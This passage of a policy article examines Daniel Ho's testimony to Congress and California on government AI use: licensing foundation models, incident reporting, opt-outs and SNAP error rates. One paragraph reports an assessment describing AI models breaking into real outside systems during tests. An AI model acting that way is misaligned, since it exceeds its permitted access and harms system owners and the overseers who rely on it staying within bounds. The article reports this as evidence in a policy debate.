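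More expert staff might have caught Idaho's mistake earlier. But Eppink wanted people to be able to catch such mistakes themselves, so they would need the same information about a system that the government has. An inventory entry saying that an agency uses AI for benefits would not have been enough for his clients. The first priority for Ariga, the GAO scientist, was telling people when AI had affected a decision about them, and he thought agencies needed skilled staff to do that properly. Eppink also favoured having agencies build their own tools, so that a company's trade secrets couldn't prevent disclosure, and agencies would need the staff Ho wanted to build them.

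Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, argued that agencies were already using early AI to monitor Americans with unpopular views on both the right and the left, according to Sawlani's summary of the hearing for a software industry association. Paul said better AI would make it easier to censor people in the name of fighting misinformation. Siegel agreed, and warned against copying China's use of technology for social control. But Siegel thought that giving up AI in government would leave the field to China, and Paul accepted its use as long as agencies protected fundamental rights.

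Someone who shares Paul's worry might see a more capable government as a more dangerous one, and none of Ho's four recommendations limits what agencies may use AI for. Ho did agree with Ariga and the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, that the country needed a federal privacy law. The inventories would do less to address Paul's worry, because the 2020 order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and sensitive uses elsewhere in government, where secret surveillance is most likely.

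## What did he tell the House about regulating AI?

Ho told the House that the government should learn more about the harms AI causes before restricting who could build it. He testified on 6 December 2023 to the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. He opposed licensing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and wanted a law requiring companies to report harms. He also objected to a White House proposal to let people opt out of AI and have a human review their case.

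The subcommittee was examining President Biden's executive order of 30 October and the draft OMB memo released two days later. Public comments on the draft had closed the day before the hearing, according to the transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024).

Ho's written statement, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Ho, 2023), describes three possible futures. In one, the government leaves abuse of AI unchecked, and criminals use cloned voices to scam people. In another, the government itself harms people with AI that it hasn't vetted properly. In the future he wanted, it protects people from bad actors and uses AI to improve their lives. His example was software at the Department of Veterans Affairs that lets doctors spend less time taking notes and more time with patients. He made six recommendations for getting there:

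- Congress should support the order's senior AI officials, with enough resources for long-term planning.
- Congress should help the country attract and keep AI talent, and create routes into public service.
- The law should require parties to report harms caused by AI.
- The government should not restrict the development of foundation models through licensing.
- Congress should fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and pass the CREATE AI Act to establish the research resource he had described to the Senate.
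- Agencies should match their safeguards to the risk, so that red tape doesn't stop them from using AI well.

The first of these drew the sharpest questions. Nancy Mace, the Republican chairwoman, pointed out that by law the draft memo had been due more than two years earlier. She asked whether agencies would meet the deadlines for the order's roughly 150 tasks. Without answering yes or no, Ho said the administration had learned from the failures of earlier orders, which he had studied, and had written clear definitions and put someone in charge at each agency. But he said Congress would have to follow up, and agencies would need skilled staff.

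Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, asked whom the new Chief AI Officers should report to, and suggested the agency's chief information officer. Ho said it depended on the resources that officer had. "Org charts matter," Connolly replied, and asked him to think about it further. Connolly recalled that 24 agencies had once had about 250 chief information officers among them. Ho agreed that fragmentation was a problem, but never said whom the new officers should report to. Some agencies later gave both jobs to one person.

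### Licensing foundation models

Under a licensing law, a developer would need the government's permission to build or release a model. Ho told the subcommittee that letting only a few well-equipped companies develop foundation models would impede safety research. "The most important forms of accountability come from oversight by many," he wrote. He added that licensing, if done poorly, would concentrate power and leave the government knowing even less than the companies.

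He was then writing a longer version of the argument with ten co-authors. It came out a year later as *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which also sets out the case for licensing. Governments already license activities, such as surgery and nuclear power, whose dangers the public can't judge for itself. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere proposed requiring developers of the riskiest models to show that they met safety standards before releasing them widely, as drug companies do. Some also wanted to require a licence for development, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. The developer would first have to assess the risks and protect the model against theft.

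The advocates' best point is that once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't take the copies back. If the model could help someone kill thousands of people, a report of the harm would come too late.

Guha and colleagues doubt that a regulator could write a test for licensing foundation models. Car crash tests imitate real accidents, but a foundation model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update models often, and the regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, was still working out how to handle updates to products with far narrower uses. A licensing agency would also need technical staff whom the government struggles to hire, and developers abroad could ignore the agency.

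Their argument about competition also draws on medicine. One study found that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.1 billion, which big companies can bear more easily than small ones. But few organisations can afford to train the most advanced AI models anyway, as Ho had argued when he asked Congress to give academics computing power. A licence that applied only to those models would stop few researchers from building anything. It could do more damage by keeping companies from publishing models that outsiders now download and study. So Ho's objection is strongest against broad licensing and any scheme that would in practice ban open models.

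Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, took a position between the two. In his written testimony, *White House Policy on AI* (Hammond, 2023), he supported the order's safety tests and reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. He thought this threshold would cover only the few companies trying to build human-level AI, though he acknowledged that dangerous abilities don't always track computing power. Guha and colleagues made the same criticism of thresholds, and later evidence supports it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

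#### Was the bioweapons risk speculative?

Ho described some of the risks behind calls for regulation as "more speculative", including the possibility that ChatGPT might help people make bioweapons. He contrasted this with harms he called "very real", such as wrongful loan denials, biased hiring software and faulty self-driving cars. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard, went further when asked whether fears about human-level AI and threats to humanity's existence were well founded. She said, "In short, no," and pointed to discrimination by systems already in use.

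The bioweapons fear came in large part from an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with passages from Wikipedia and found them substantially similar. This is a weak test because their table compares individual facts and leaves out the help with troubleshooting laboratory work that the MIT researchers had reported. A chatbot that can answer follow-up questions may be more useful than an encyclopaedia with the same facts. But the MIT exercise didn't measure how much the chatbots added to an ordinary web search either.

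Later evidence counts against Ho's description. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against biological and other weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Those cases show that advanced models can cause harm their developers neither intended nor expected, though they don't show that AI can help make a bioweapon.

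Guha and colleagues also proposed tighter checks on laboratories that make genetic material to order. This remains good advice because the checks would make a biological attack harder wherever the attacker got the instructions, though they would not stop a model from breaking into computer networks.

#### Licensing in 2026

By late 2026 the federal government had something close to a licensing system, although Congress had not passed a licensing law. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions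 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The policy writer Dean Ball had reached the same conclusion in June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*.

Ho had warned about a few companies building AI out of public view, and this arrangement does little to prevent that. It also complicates his case, because rejecting a licensing law didn't keep officials from blocking models. A good law could at least give developers a published standard to meet and a way to appeal.

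Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress, none of them yet law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Guha and colleagues had advised against a single AI regulator, because at least eight agencies already had powers over AI and knew their own fields better. Ho's recommendation to the House was about development rather than release, but the problems of writing a test and handling updates apply to both.

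### Adverse event reporting

As an alternative, Ho proposed requiring parties to tell the government when AI caused harm. He told Representative Tim Burchett, who feared that Congress would overregulate, that these reports would let the government write rules for harms that had actually happened. NAIAC had also recommended a pilot of such a system.

Ho modeled his proposal on the existing reporting systems for cybersecurity and medical devices. A manufacturer that learns its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths too. A single report rarely proves that the device caused the harm, but a cluster of similar reports can lead the FDA to investigate, issue a warning or seek a recall.

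A lender might report that its AI software had been rejecting qualified applicants, and a regulator that received several such reports about one product could investigate the developer. Guha and colleagues wanted voluntary reports as well as mandatory ones. They thought this reporting system would adapt to new risks and need little technical capacity from the government.

That last claim seems optimistic. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, and someone has to work out which matter. Many AI harms are also harder to notice than a failed pacemaker. A person refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision, and the lender may not know that it was wrong. A reporting law would have to define a reportable harm and specify whether the developer or the user must report it. Without some duty to check for errors, the law could also reward companies that don't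 look for them.

Some laws have since required incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. Both laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, which Ho thought speculative, and don't cover the loan denials and biased hiring he thought real. The California law might not even cover a model that broke into a company's network if it injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer. The European Union's broader AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including breaches of fundamental rights, so it could cover hiring software.

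Self-driving cars, Ho's remaining example, already had their own reporting system. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

### Opting out of AI

Ho praised the draft OMB memo as "exemplary" on the risks and opportunities of AI, but criticised its proposal to let people opt out of AI. His example was the Postal Service, which uses AI to read handwritten zip codes. He said that if everyone could insist on a human reader, the Postal Service would have to hire thousands of people to read digits. The stakes are also low, because a misread code usually only delays a letter. Ho told the subcommittee that the Postal Service had used AI this way since 1965, but the machines of that time read printed addresses.

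The example is an objection to a universal right to opt out, which OMB hadn't proposed. OMB's opt-out was an extra safeguard for AI that affected people's rights, such as their access to benefits, and mail sorting probably wouldn't qualify. Two industry witnesses gave better grounds for concern. Kate Goodloe of BSA, a software trade group, said the definitions were broad enough for two agencies to classify the same system differently. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation feared that officials would then avoid AI out of caution, and he wanted an exemption for some cybersecurity tools.

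The final memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), kept the opt-out but limited it. Agencies had to offer a human alternative "where practicable", and a Chief AI Officer could waive the requirement if the alternative would be less fair or cause the agency undue hardship. These limits addressed most of Ho's objection. People harmed by an AI-assisted decision also got a right to human review and an appeal process, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*.

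The 2025 replacement, M-25-21, has one category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, housing, credit or employment, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact and, where appropriate, give people human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies no longer have to offer an opt-out, so people have no general right to avoid the software.

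#### The 44% error rate

Ho also argued that human review is often poor. He said that denials of SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food, were "inaccurate 44% of the time", and that the government could not "human" its way out of such problems.

The 44% is a real error rate for cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended food benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, counts an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was unclear or late, or staff didn't follow the right procedure. Correct decisions can therefore count as errors, so the rate doesn't measure how often states wrongly deny people benefits.

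USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* lists an overall error rate of 44.5% for 2023, but the decision itself was wrong in only 17% of cases. If 2022 was similar, Ho's figure was more than double the rate of wrong decisions. One wrong decision in six is still bad for families who need food, but many of the other errors could be addressed with clearer letters and better deadlines, which don't require AI.

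The rates also varied between states, from 8% in South Dakota to 80% in the District of Columbia in 2022, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2023). Caseloads differ, but the gap suggests that staff in some states were avoiding most of these errors under the same federal programme. That is hard to reconcile with Ho's claim that people can't fix the problem.

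Chowdhury proposed that before adopting AI for a high-risk purpose, an agency should ask whether it would do better than spending the same money on improving the current system. She called AI "a hammer in search of a nail". Hammond worried more about delay. He feared that the new AI officers would spend their time "policing the phantom risks posed by basic machine learning", and wanted a single government-wide approval for common AI tools. Ho's principle of matching safeguards to risk is compatible with both views, but his SNAP example left out the comparison Chowdhury wanted, which would have been useful there.

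### Testimony to California's Senate

Ho gave similar advice to California on 21 February 2024, at a joint hearing of two state Senate committees on how government should use AI. Senator Bill Dodd said in opening the hearing that new tools were quickly becoming available to the public sector, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). Ho recommended that the state bring technical talent into public service, widen access to computing power and data, and close the gap between what companies and the government know about AI's risks. California's 2025 frontier AI law included versions of the last two recommendations, through a plan for a public computing cluster and provisions for incident reports.
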